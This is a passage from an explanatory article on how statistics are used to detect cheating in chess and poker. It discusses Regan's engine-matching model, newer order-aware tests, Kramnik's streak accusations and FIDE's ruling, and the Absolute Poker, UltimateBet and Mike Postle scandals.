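In a 72-page report published in October, Chess.com, the largest chess website, alleged that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and August 2020, some of them for prize money. That went well beyond what he had admitted. Chess.com said he had privately confessed in 2020, when it closed his account. It had no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game, it said, though it considered some of his in-person results suspicious. Chess.com had a stake in the dispute because it was buying Carlsen's company, Play Magnus.

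Niemann denied the wider allegations and sued Carlsen, Play Magnus, Chess.com, its executive Daniel Rensch and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for $100 million, alleging defamation and an unlawful boycott. In June 2023 a federal judge dismissed the competition claims and declined to rule on the others, which Niemann could still have brought in state court. The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on the site again but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. No court decided whether he had cheated. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

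### Why both analyses can be right

Regan and Chess.com mostly examined different games, although many people thought they had reached opposite conclusions. The latest games on Chess.com's list were from August 2020, and the two years of games Regan analyzed began at about that time. A player could have cheated online as a teenager and played honestly afterwards. According to Chess.com's report, Regan also believed Niemann had cheated in several of the earlier online events.

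Chess.com also had data on window switching, which isn't available from a list of moves or from in-person games. Rensch wrote to Niemann that he had played much better when he switched windows during his moves. An honest player may switch windows, but has no obvious reason to play better after doing so.

A z-score of 4.5 would be enough for a finding of cheating in online play, but not in person. Niemann's admissions of online cheating complicate this, because someone who has cheated online is presumably more likely than the average grandmaster to cheat in person, though nobody has a good estimate of how much more likely. Regan accepts that the usual allowances for low cheating rates matter less when a player has an earlier incident.

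A normal z-score does not show that every move was honest. Regan says he accepted less sensitivity to make his model more robust and easier to explain. His results are strong evidence against Niemann relying on an engine throughout his rise, but much weaker evidence about whether he had help with a single move in a single game.

### How much a few engine moves help

A confession gave Regan a rare chance to test the model on moves known to come from an engine. The French grandmaster Sébastien Feller won an individual gold medal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a team event. In 2012 Cyril Marzolo confessed to having helped him with most of his moves in four of his nine games. Regan analysed 71 moves from those games. The model predicted a match rate of 60.1 percent, and the actual rate was 71.8 percent, which gives a z-score of only 2.18. The test based on average loss gave a higher score, 3.37,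 perhaps because the match test used a different engine from the one Marzolo reportedly used. The IPR for these moves was 3240.

In the other five games, Feller matched the engine less often than predicted. Without the confession, an analyst would have had to average the two groups or guess which games to test. Neither part of the test would have reached the 5.00 threshold on the assisted moves, even though the cheating was extensive.

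A more cautious cheat could use far less help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much this limited help would raise a player's score. He set two copies of Stockfish to play at a rating of 1500 and let a full-strength copy, rated 3190, choose up to a fixed number of moves for White. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each average score below comes from a million games.

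| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

For the last two results, Keren's program compared the likely gain from using the engine immediately with the gain from saving it for a later move. By the standard rating formula, one well-timed engine move is worth about 140 rating points and two are worth about 255. The timing matters more than the number of moves.

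People would probably gain less, because they are worse than the weakened engine at winning from a good position. Keren compared the games with human games at the same level and estimated that one engine move would raise a person's score to about 0.63, equivalent to about 85 rating points. The experiment is weak evidence of how much grandmasters would gain. They make fewer serious mistakes for an engine to correct, but are better at using an advantage.

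Help on this scale would hardly affect the total number of matches. Suppose the master in the earlier example takes two engine moves per game, 18 in all, and saves them for difficult positions. He would have found about 6 of the 18 anyway, so he gains about 12 matches. This raises his expected z-score by only about 1.5 after the correction, too little to support a case even if officials also found a phone. At that rate he would need to cheat in about a dozen tournaments before his combined z-score was likely to reach 5. His rating would probably rise in the meantime, and the model would then predict more matches for him.

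### Help timed for hard positions

A cheat can also match the engine as often as an honest player would. Suppose a player faces an easy position, where the chance of a match is 0.9, and a hard one, where it is 0.2. An honest player will most likely match in the first and miss in the second. A cheat could take the engine's move in the hard position and deliberately miss the easy one. Both have one match against an expected 1.1, so they get the same z-score, even though Regan's model gives the honest pattern a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the cheat's a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

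Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, prove this in general and propose a test that takes the order of the moves into account. Its main ingredient is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t q_t\,(c_{t-1} - c_{t+1})$$

where q is the quality of the player's move at turn t and c is the difficulty of the position at the turn before or after. The sum is high when the best moves come just after the difficulty has peaked. An honest player tends to play worse in hard positions, but this does not push the sum consistently in either direction. The test combines this measure with five similar ones and scores how far each game differs from a set of honest reference games.

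The test then starts a running total at 1 and, after each game, multiplies it by a factor that depends on how unusual the game was. The factor is 0.64 for a score that half of honest games exceed and 4.45 for a score that only one honest game in 100 exceeds. If the total reaches 100, the test flags the player. For an honest player the factor averages no more than 1, so the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. Officials can therefore check after every game without increasing the risk of a false positive.

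All of Turk and Polson's results come from simulated games. In one simulation they gave honest players roughly Carlsen's published accuracy, then created cheats by moving the best moves to the hardest positions. Both groups had the same match rate, average loss and z-score (−1.05), so Regan's score could do no better than chance at telling them apart. The order-aware score ranked a cheating game above an honest one 75 percent of the time. Over 40 games, the sequential test caught 61 percent of the cheats and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the honest players.

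Real cheats could not rearrange their games so neatly. In the simulation, move quality is a number that the program can transfer from one position to another. On a real board, a player who deliberately misses an obvious recapture may end up a whole piece down, so it is much harder to keep both the match rate and the average loss the same. In Turk and Polson's main simulation, the improvement also comes one turn after the hard position. A cheat would more naturally use the engine's move in the hard position itself. The rearranged games do put the best moves in the hard positions, so they are the more relevant test.

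The order-aware test cannot replace Regan's. When the simulated cheat took a little help on every move, a score based on match rate and average move quality perfectly separated the cheated games from the honest ones, while the order-aware score did little better than chance. Turk and Polson recommend combining the two.

The new test also struggles to detect light cheating. In another simulation, cheats used the engine for a fixed number of their 40 moves per game. Over a 40-game match, the test caught 79 percent of those who used it for 12 moves, 15 percent of those who used it for 8, and practically none of those who used it for 5 or fewer, though Keren's cheats needed it for only one or two.

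The 1 percent error rate would also be much too high for routine use. It applies to each player, so screening 100,000 honest players could produce up to 1,000 false positives. To make the test as strict as a z-score of 5, officials would have to raise the flagging level from 100 to about 3.5 million. By Turk and Polson's formula, catching even a blatant cheat would then typically take 48 games, up from about 15.

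The guarantee also requires reference games that represent the player's current honest play. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time limit can make honest games look unusual. The test would therefore be hard to use on a young player who is improving quickly, as Niemann was in 2022.

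## A winning streak as evidence: Kramnik's accusations against Nakamura and others

The next big cheating dispute in chess began with game results rather than the moves that Regan's model examines. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, used his Chess.com blog to question a run of 46 online blitz games in which Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, had won 45 and drawn one. Each player had three minutes per game. "I believe that everyone would find this interesting," Kramnik wrote, as quoted in *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*. He never quite accused Nakamura of cheating, but most readers took his post as an accusation.

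Kramnik listed several of Nakamura's runs and compared his score in each with the strength of the opposition, which made his case stronger than a simple appeal to how often Nakamura won. He calculated that Nakamura had played the 46 games at the level of a 3627-rated player, when his actual rating was about 3300. He later told FIDE that he looks for "overperforming streaks" rather than winning streaks. The distinction is sensible, since a grandmaster would be expected to beat fifty beginners in a row. Kramnik also said he was asking for an investigation and that other top players shared his view of how common online cheating was.

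Nakamura's performance rating of 3627 is less impressive than it looks, because a single result can change the rating greatly when a score is nearly perfect. By the standard formula, turning one of his 45 wins into a loss would have lowered it by nearly 200 points, and turning the draw into a win would have made it infinite.

### How unlikely was the streak?

Shiva Maharaj, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov tested the argument in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*. Nakamura's opponents had an average rating about 366 points below his, which gives him a chance of winning each game of

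$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-366/400}} \approx 0.89.$$

There are 46 places in the run where the one game he did not win could fall. The probability of exactly 45 wins is therefore

$$46 \times 0.89^{45} \times 0.11,$$

which comes to 0.0286, or about 1 in 35, before rounding the win probability.

Concluding that Nakamura had only a 3 percent chance of being honest would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which has sent people to prison. At the trial of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering two infant sons, the prosecution put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million. This number was wrong because it was calculated as if the deaths were independent. Even with a correct number, the court would have needed to compare it with the chance that a mother murders two of her children, which is also tiny.

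Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov used a base rate of one cheat in 10,000 players, a figure from Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion. They assumed that a cheat would certainly have produced the streak, so the Bayes factor was 1 ÷ 0.0286, or 35. Multiplying the base rate by 35 gives odds of 1 to 286 that Nakamura cheated, or a 99.65 percent chance that he was honest. With a base rate of one cheat in 500, the chance that he was honest falls to about 93.5 percent.

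Anand's figure was a personal estimate, quoted in a Hindustan Times headline as "it must be 1 in 10,000. But there are millions of games". He may have been counting games rather than players. Regan's estimate for online play, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, is at least a hundred times higher. Neither figure is specific to elite grandmasters. *A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, argues that Nakamura would have risked his whole career for little gain by using an engine. That is a fair reason to set the starting probability that he cheated below the average for online players, although nobody has measured how far below.

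A cheat who never failed would have won all 46 games, so it is wrong to assume that a cheat would certainly have produced the streak. If a cheat has the same chance of winning every game, the probability of exactly 45 wins out of 46 is at most 37 percent. The Bayes factor is therefore at most 13, and the assumption overstated the evidence against Nakamura.

The calculation also made Nakamura look more innocent by wrongly treating the rating formula's expected score, in which a draw counts as half a point, as the probability of a win. It also didn't distinguish between drawing the remaining game and losing it. In *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2025), Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, calculated the probability game by game and handled draws separately. He put the probability of scoring at least 45.5 between 1 in 521 and 1 in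 192, depending on which games he used to fit the formulas.

Using average ratings seems to explain little of the difference. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov checked this by varying the win probability between 0.85 and 0.90, which changed the probability of a clean sweep by about half a percent. That range is narrow, but Rosenthal's formula allows a better check. It predicts draws in 5 or 6 percent of games at a gap of 366 points. Using that rate with average ratings gives a probability of about 1 in 210, close to his game-by-game figures.

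The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these choices. Both columns still assume that a cheater would certainly have produced the result.

| Base rate of cheating | Chance Nakamura was honest, if the streak had a 1-in-35 probability | The same, if it had a 1-in-192 probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.65% | 98% |
| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 34% |

The last figure would be worrying if somebody had settled on those 46 games before Nakamura played them.

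### Choosing the streak after seeing it

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked the streak out of more than 3,500 games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov reject this objection because they say it violates the likelihood principle. According to that principle, evidence bears on two hypotheses only through the probability each gives to the observed data, so results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant, as is the experimenter's reason for stopping.

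Bayesian Spectacles' *A Chess Scandal Revisited* illustrates the principle with a coin that lands heads nine times and then tails. Those ten tosses are the same evidence about the coin whether the experimenter planned to toss it ten times or to stop at the first tail. But the principle does not justify taking the ten tosses from a much longer record and ignoring the rest. Nakamura's other games were also played, so they belong in the calculation.

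A rough calculation shows how much they matter. A record of 3,500 games contains 76 separate stretches of 46. If Nakamura was honest and faced similar opponents throughout, the chance of at least one streak this unlikely was

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{192}\right)^{76} \approx 0.33,$$

and higher still once overlapping stretches count too. The existence of such a streak somewhere in the record is therefore at most three times as probable if he cheated as if he didn't. With the 1-in-35 probability, the chance is 89 percent and the Bayes factor falls to about 1.1, which is practically no evidence at all.

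An accuser could keep the full Bayes factor of 192 by alleging that Nakamura cheated in those 46 games and no others. His remaining games would then be equally probable under both explanations and wouldn't affect the result. But this allegation has a much lower base rate. If one player in 10,000 cheats, always in a single stretch that is equally likely to be any of the 76, then only one in 760,000 cheats in this particular stretch. The Bayes factor of 192 raises the odds that Nakamura did so to only about 1 to 4,000. The mistake is to combine the Bayes factor for the chosen stretch with the base rate for the whole record.

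Some critics of the likelihood principle read it much as Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov do. Error Statistics' *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015) argues that anyone who accepts the principle loses the direct way of allowing for cherry-picking, and treats this as a reason to reject it. The principle does rule out corrections based on how often a procedure would mislead, but Bayesians can still allow for selection by including all the data, as in the calculation above. They cannot ignore the problem, though. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) points out that reporting the most extreme of many results as if it were typical misleads readers whichever school of statistics produced it.

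Nakamura was therefore right to object. Bayesian Spectacles suggests using a suspicious streak fairly, by forming a hypothesis from it and testing that hypothesis on games played before or after the streak.

Kramnik replied that Bayesian Spectacles had missed the point, because he had identified several streaks. The blog conceded this, but several streaks picked for being extreme have the same problem as one streak picked that way. To find out whether Nakamura had too many streaks, somebody had to estimate how many an honest player with his record would be expected to have.

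### Simulating ten years of games

Rosenthal did this without payment, at the request of Chess.com's chief executive, Erik Allebest. Chess.com supplied 293,047 games by seven top players, including 57,421 that Nakamura played between January 2014 and July 2024.

He first fitted a formula for White's expected score, where A is White's rating and B is Black's:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(A - B + 18)/381}}$$

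The 18 is the advantage of moving first, in rating points. A second formula gives the probability of a draw, which is about 12 percent between equal players and shrinks as the rating gap widens. The probability of a win is the expected score minus half the probability of a draw.

Rosenthal then checked whether Nakamura had hot and cold spells. Once he accounted for the ratings, a good result in one game predicted almost nothing about the next, so he could treat the games as independent. He defined a streak as a run with no losses and at most one draw, and calculated each streak's probability given the actual opponents. Long streaks were often unremarkable. The longest lasted 121 games, but the opponents had an average rating of only 1579, and Nakamura had a 12.8 percent chance of completing it.

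Finally, Rosenthal simulated the whole record 10,000 times, using the same opponents and the win probabilities expected from honest play, and compared the rarest streaks in each simulation with the rarest real ones. Kramnik criticised an early version for mixing games with different time limits. He also thought Nakamura's own games should not help set the standard for judging him, and he pointed to streaks in 2024. Rosenthal reran the analysis to address each objection.

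| Nakamura's games included | Probability of the 46-game streak | Probability of his rarest streak | Simulations with a streak at least as rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 57,421 | 1 in 521 | 1 in 6,943 | 45% |
| 35,449 three-minute games | 1 in 231 | 1 in 3,380 | 46% |
| The same, with formulas fitted to other players' games | 1 in 192 | 1 in 2,662 | 55% |
| 2,312 three-minute games from 2024 | not in this period | 1 in 76 | 84% |

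In March 2020, Nakamura had a streak that was even less likely than the famous one, scoring 40.5 out of 41 against opponents with an average rating of 3008. Nearly half the simulations contained a streak at least as unlikely as this.

The simulations also address Kramnik's point about several streaks. Across all time limits, the most unusual feature of Nakamura's record was four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, and 12.3 percent of simulations also had four such streaks. In the three-minute games, the 46-game streak was only his sixth rarest when judged by formulas fitted to other players, and about 98 percent of simulations had a sixth-rarest streak that was even less likely. If anything, he had fewer improbable streaks than the model predicts for an honest player.

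Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen had so few long streaks. Carlsen had one streak with a probability below 1 in 200, while Nakamura had 21. But Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and his average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with Nakamura's 400.

The analysis takes Nakamura's rating as given, which is a serious limitation. As Rosenthal acknowledges, a player who cheated steadily in every game would earn a high rating, and the streaks would then look normal for that rating. A player who cheated in every other game might have no long streaks. The analysis shows that the streaks are not evidence against Nakamura, but it cannot show that he was honest.

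Results like these would be poor evidence even without the selection problem. Nakamura could expect about 41 points from the 46 games without cheating, so an engine could have added at most about five. Bayesian Spectacles doubts that any analysis of his results could reveal much about computer help, because he already beats nearly everyone he plays. His moves are more informative. When FIDE's Fair Play Commission investigated Kramnik's claims, Regan found no evidence that Nakamura had cheated in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event.

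### Navara, Naroditsky and the FIDE ruling

Kramnik later published statistics about other players. According to *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026), FIDE's management board complained that in May 2024 he had posted a list of twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays", with the word "Enjoy". Kramnik said the phrase was a joke about the event in general, and that he was not responsible for how others read accurate figures.

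The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused him panic attacks, trouble sleeping and, in June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. His rapid rating fell by 68 points. Kramnik denies accusing Navara of cheating, and says that Navara misread a post that Kramnik promptly clarified. Kramnik has sued Navara, Chess.com and the website Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

Kramnik also repeatedly questioned the play of Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster popular for his teaching videos and livestreams. In October 2024 he publicly asked Chess.com whether it had allowed Naroditsky to use an engine. Naroditsky denied cheating, and Regan found no evidence of it in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games either. In his last livestream, Naroditsky said that since Kramnik's allegations, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions", according to ABC News'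 *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. A toxicology report found that an accidental overdose had caused an abnormal heartbeat. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death in its report on Kramnik for context, without implying causation, and Kramnik denies any connection.

The commission had asked Regan, the grandmaster David Smerdon and the statistician Jeff Sonas to review Kramnik's claims. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the 50 top blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks were consistent with ordinary variation. Regan and Sonas supported Rosenthal's method. All three objected to Kramnik's use of accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct. Kramnik accused the reviewers of bias, said nobody could replicate their work, and declined to answer the panel's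 questions because he disputed its jurisdiction.

On 3 July 2026, three members of FIDE's Ethics & Disciplinary Commission banned Kramnik from FIDE competitions and official chess roles for two years. They suspended the second year on condition that he commit no further breach during a three-year probation, and added 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for four years and a €25,000 fine. All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing as a role model, and a majority also found that he had made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations.

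They explicitly declined to rule on whether Kramnik's method works. He had not fully disclosed it, so the experts could examine only parts of it, and he maintained that they had misunderstood what he was measuring. FIDE therefore concluded that the experts' report could not definitively prove the method unreliable.

Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel, thought this undermined the finding on unfounded accusations. In his dissent, he argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that a report based on fragments could not refute Kramnik's model. He also cited public complaints about online cheating by other leading players as grounds for reasonable suspicion.

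The majority had the better argument on evidence. An accuser needs grounds that other people can check, and an undisclosed method does not provide them, even if it works. General complaints about online cheating may raise the estimated base rate, but they don't show whether a particular player cheated. The majority allowed that Kramnik's analysis might have justified a private inquiry, for which FIDE has a confidential procedure. According to the ruling, the people who run other detection systems do not use them to publish data about named players.

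Kramnik appealed his ban to the Court of Arbitration for Sport that July, according to Life.ru's *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики* (2026). The ban may not be final, since the court scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026).

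## Poker players who could see hidden cards

Poker allows a sharper test for cheating than chess does, because a chess player accused of using an engine could have found the move themselves, but nobody can work out an opponent's exact cards just by thinking harder. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, called hole cards, and combines them with up to five shared cards that everyone sees. A strong player can work out from the bets which hands an opponent probably has. But if two hidden hands fit everything visible equally well, an honest player has no way to tell which one the opponent holds.

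### Do the decisions depend on the hidden cards?

Let A be a player's action (fold, call or raise) and H the opponents' hidden cards. Let L be everything the player could legitimately know, including their own cards, the shared cards, the bets so far and the opponents' habits. An honest player's decisions satisfy

$$P(A \mid L, H) = P(A \mid L)$$

Once an analyst knows L, learning H does not help predict an honest player's action. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The analyst should account for L first because honest decisions depend indirectly on the hidden cards. Opponents tend to bet more with strong hands, and sensible players fold more often to large bets, so they fold more often to strong hands without seeing them.

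Take the earlier example of a $100 bet into a $100 pot, where one bet in three is a bluff and calling with a hand that beats only a bluff breaks even on average. Suppose the bet comes on the river, the last of the shared cards, and an analyst finds 30 of these decisions, alike in everything the player could see. The player called ten times:

| Opponent's hidden hand | Calls | Folds |
|---|---|---|
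| Bluff | 9 | 1 |
| Better hand | 1 | 19 |

If the calls did not depend on the hidden cards, about three of the ten would have been against bluffs. Of the 30,045,015 ways to choose ten hands out of 30, 201 include at least nine of the ten bluffs, so the chance of calling this well without illicit information is about 1 in 150,000. Ten random calls would have broken even on average, but these ten won $1,700.

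One good decision is very weak evidence that a player can see hidden cards. Someone who sees the cards will always call a bluff. If an honest player calls a third of the time, a correct call has a Bayes factor of 3 and a correct fold only 1.5.

Unlike Regan's test, this one doesn't require estimating how well an honest person can play. Even a perfect poker program would pass it. If Libratus couldn't see its opponents' cards, its calls would have caught bluffs no more often than the bets and its own cards could explain.

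In practice, no two decisions are alike, so an analyst has to model how the player responds to the visible situation, then check whether adding the hidden cards improves the predictions. The test also wrongly flags honest players if L leaves out something they could legitimately notice, such as an opponent's trembling hand.

### How many hands a win rate needs

Suspicion usually begins with a player's winnings. Poker players measure their win rate in big blinds per 100 hands to compare results at different stakes. Libratus, for example, won at a rate of 14.7. Luck makes this number very unreliable over short periods. The standard deviation in no-limit hold'em is roughly 100 big blinds per 100 hands. For pot-limit Omaha, a related game with bigger swings, SolvePLO's *Poker Variance Calculator* uses 140 by default.

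If σ is that standard deviation and n is the number of hands, the standard error of the win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n/100}}$$

With a σ of 100, the standard error is 10 big blinds after 10,000 hands and 1 after a million. Advanced Poker Training's *Sample Poker Session Analysis Report* warns that even after 20,000 hands, a player's true win rate may be half or double the measured one.

Suppose a suspected cheat wins 50 big blinds per 100 hands in a game where the best honest players win 10. The number of hands needed for a z-score of 5 is

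$$n = 100 \times \left(\frac{5 \times 100}{50 - 10}\right)^2 = 15{,}625$$

With Omaha's standard deviation, it would take nearly twice as many hands. If the suspect won only 15 big blinds per 100 hands, it would take a million hands. A cheat who looks at the hidden cards only occasionally could therefore play for years without an unusual win rate. The cheats whom players exposed in the two big online scandals were much greedier.

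### Absolute Poker and UltimateBet

In August 2007, professional poker player Todd Witteles lost $15,000 on the website Absolute Poker to a newcomer called Greycat, who made big bets with weak hands. Witteles thought Greycat was a bad player on a lucky run, according to HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), which draws on an investigation by The Washington Post and CBS. Other players following the games began to wonder publicly whether Greycat could see the hidden cards.

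The next month, an account called Potripper won $428,520 in a tournament with a $1,000 entry fee, taking all 20 hands of the final against Marco Johnson. Absolute Poker denied that its software had any account that could see other players' cards. On 12 October it announced that its internal investigation had found such an account to be impossible, as Card Player reported.

By then Johnson had asked the company for the records of his own hands, and it had accidentally sent him a spreadsheet of 65,000 lines. CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008) reports that the spreadsheet contained every card from thousands of games, along with account details and internet addresses. Poker players normally never learn what an opponent folded, but with the spreadsheet they could compare Potripper's decisions with the hidden cards.

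Two of them, Nat Arem and Serge Ravitch, found betting patterns that made sense only if Potripper and several other accounts could see the hidden cards. Ravitch told CBS that one suspect always went all in when an opponent was bluffing and always folded when the opponent had a real hand. This nearly matches the pattern in the table above, although Ravitch was summarizing when he said "always", not reporting a count.

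The file also suggested how the hidden cards could have reached Potripper. According to The Register's *Absolute Poker probed for insider cheating* (2007), someone using an Absolute Poker internet address had watched one of Potripper's games. Potripper's folding changed after the observer joined, and one later fold was against a pair of kings. The players traced an address in the file to the modem of an Absolute Poker employee. But an address identifies a connection, not the person using it, and some players publicly accused a man who the company said was not involved.

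Michael Josem, an Australian computer security expert, calculated that Potripper's win rate was 15 standard deviations above the average, which he compared to winning a one-in-a-million jackpot six times in a row. If win rates followed a bell curve, the result would be much rarer than that. Nobody can know whether they follow the curve so far from the average, but luck was not a serious explanation in either case.

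The economist Steven Levitt wrote on Freakonomics that the players using the suspected accounts had apparently started losing on purpose, perhaps to hide their success. In one hand, a player called the last bet with an unpaired two and three, which could not beat any other hand. Losses like that lower a player's win rate but make the decisions look even stranger.

Later in October, Absolute Poker admitted to an internal security breach and began refunding $1.6 million. It had secretly agreed not to name or sue the cheat, whom it described as a consultant with managerial responsibilities, in exchange for an explanation of how he had done it. In January 2008 its regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, found that one person using several screen names had exploited a software flaw for about six weeks, and fined the company $500,000. Computerworld's *Online poker cheating demonstrates insider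 risk* reports that the commission also found that Absolute Poker had deleted important gaming logs, which made the leaked copy more important.

The scandal at UltimateBet, a sister site, was much larger. David Paredes lost $70,000 there to an account called NioNio in July 2007, but did not suspect cheating until he compared notes with another player who had lost to it. They found that NioNio had won about $300,000 in 3,000 hands. According to a news report reposted by Marcus (2008), Josem compared the account with 870 others with at least 2,500 recorded hands, and found that NioNio's win rate was 10 standard deviations above their average.

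This comparison probably exaggerated how unusual NioNio was. Luck has less effect on accounts with much longer records, so including them makes the normal range look too narrow for an account with only 3,000 hands. But even a z-score of 5, half the figure, would be far too rare to expect by chance among fewer than a thousand accounts.

UltimateBet said former employees had secretly built a way to see players' cards into the software. It admitted that it should have investigated the winning statistics earlier. The accounts had VIP status from the previous owners, so the company had checked them less closely than others. In its final decision, reported in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*, the commission counted 23 accounts with 117 usernames and dated the cheating from June 2003 to December 2007. Changing names makes a cheat harder for other players to recognize.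 It also makes the cheating harder to detect statistically, because each name has a shorter record and therefore a larger standard error.

The commission named Russ Hamilton, the 1994 World Series of Poker champion, as the person primarily responsible. In its September 2008 statement, reproduced by the Poker Players Alliance (2008), it cited "clear and convincing evidence" but did not publish that evidence. Frank Catania, the investigator it hired, said the player accounts pointed directly to Hamilton, whose lawyer scoffed at the accusations. The Ringer's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Poker World* (2019) reports that in recordings leaked five years later, Hamilton admitted to being behind the cheating.

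An interim estimate put the losses at $6.1 million, but CBS and The Washington Post reported more than $20 million. The commission fined UltimateBet $1.5 million and ordered it to repay the players, but did not close the site, although Catania had suggested it might. The commission's neutrality was open to question because the owner of both sites had helped set it up.

### Mike Postle

In 2019 poker players tried to apply the same kind of reasoning to games at a real table. Stones Gambling Hall, a casino near Sacramento, streamed some of its games. Sensors in the table read electronic chips in the cards so that viewers could see every hand, and a half-hour delay was supposed to stop anyone from passing the information to the players. Mike Postle was the most successful player in the stream's history. That September Veronica Brill, who played in the games and commentated on them, publicly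 questioned his results.

One forum poster calculated that Postle had won in 62 of 69 streamed sessions, making more than $250,000 in 277 hours, or about $900 an hour. Matt Berkey, a professional who had played against him, told CapRadio that an elite player would make $100 to $150 an hour at those stakes (*Poker Player Under Investigation For Cheating At Sacramento Area Gambling Hall*, 2019).

A rough calculation suggests that luck alone cannot explain the gap. At about 30 hands an hour, 277 hours is about 8,300 hands. With a big blind of $10, Postle would have won about 300 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with at most 50 for Berkey's elite player. If the standard deviation was 100 big blinds per 100 hands, the difference between those win rates has a z-score of 23. Postle's standard deviation was surely higher, because he played wildly, often with a lot of money on the table. But it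 would have to be about 450 to bring the z-score down to 5.

The calculation relies on one poster's tally, though, and it combines games with very different stakes. Some had blinds of $1 and $3, while Postle won $21,000 in a single night of a $10/$25/$50 game in September. A proper analysis would convert each session's result into big blinds before adding them up.

The number of sessions Postle won is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the odds depend heavily on how often an excellent player wins. The chance of winning at least 62 out of 69 sessions is about 1 in 13,000 for a player who wins 70 percent of the time, but about 1 in 44 for one who wins 80 percent. Nobody knows the right percentage for Postle's style of play. Some players also win more sessions by leaving when they are ahead, although Postle reportedly stayed until the stream ended.

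Critics also compiled individual decisions. In January Postle held a pair of sixes, which made a straight with the shared cards 2-3-4-5, but he folded to a large bet from an opponent who had a flush. In September he folded a pair of jacks against Marle Cordeiro, who had the best possible straight.

Neither fold is strange by itself. The Ringer concedes this about the first, since the shared cards made a flush possible. Brill's complaint was that Postle would call or raise in nearly identical situations when his opponents had weaker hands. If true, this would violate conditional independence, but a collection of clips cannot establish it. Postle played nearly half the hands he received, about 4,000 on the estimate above, so some of his folds were bound to be both surprising and correct. To test Brill's claim, an analyst would have to define the situation in advance, then count every comparable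 decision in the stream's archive, including the wrong ones.

The analyst would also need to know Postle's own cards. In one disputed hand, the stream showed him holding a pair of eights, which gave him a full house, but he only called a bet from an opponent with a bigger full house. Postle said the sensors had misread his cards and he actually held an eight and a seven. According to Card Player's *Poker Player Accused Of Cheating On Low-Stakes Live-Streamed Cash Games*, he gave a similar explanation for another hand. With the cards he described, both plays would have been ordinary. Berkey, who owned the same kind of equipment, said it almost never misread a hand and doubted that misreads would keep happening in one player's strangest hands.

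Postle denied cheating. He said he had been winning with the same style for 16 years and could read his opponents because he had studied human behaviour. Potripper, who never saw an opponent's face, could not have used this explanation. Postle's explanation is hard to rule out from the cards alone, because physical signs of nerves or confidence belong to L but do not appear in a record of the bets.

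If Postle won by reading people, he should have been much better at telling bluffs from strong hands than at telling which strong hands beat his. An opponent with a very strong hand will usually look confident whether or not Postle's hand is slightly better. If he was equally good at both, leaked cards would be the more likely explanation.

Viewers also searched the videos for a device. They noticed that Postle kept his phone between his legs and often looked down before acting. The Ringer's writer, who believed Postle was cheating, describes moving on from the phone to a bulge in Postle's hat and the position of his keys, and wondering whether this was just paranoia. People who expect to find a hidden device can see signs of one in ordinary objects.

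Stones said its first investigation had found no evidence of cheating, then suspended the broadcasts in October and hired a former US attorney to investigate. Dozens of players sued Postle, the casino and the tournament director who ran the stream. In June 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claims without deciding whether Postle had cheated. He dismissed most of the claims against Postle because California has a strong policy of keeping gambling disputes out of the civil courts, according to Card Player's *Judge Dismisses Cheating Charges Against Mike Postle*.

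The judge allowed the players to amend their claims against the casino and the director, but most of the players settled, and he closed the case that November, according to the docket in Justia's *Brill et al v. Postle et al* (2019). Postle sued several of his critics for $330 million for defamation and later dropped the suit. He still says he is innocent. The director had always said so too, but years later he put the chance that Postle was innocent at about 80 percent, as Card Player's *Stones Cheating Scandal Whistleblower Veronica Brill Releases Series About Allegations* reports.

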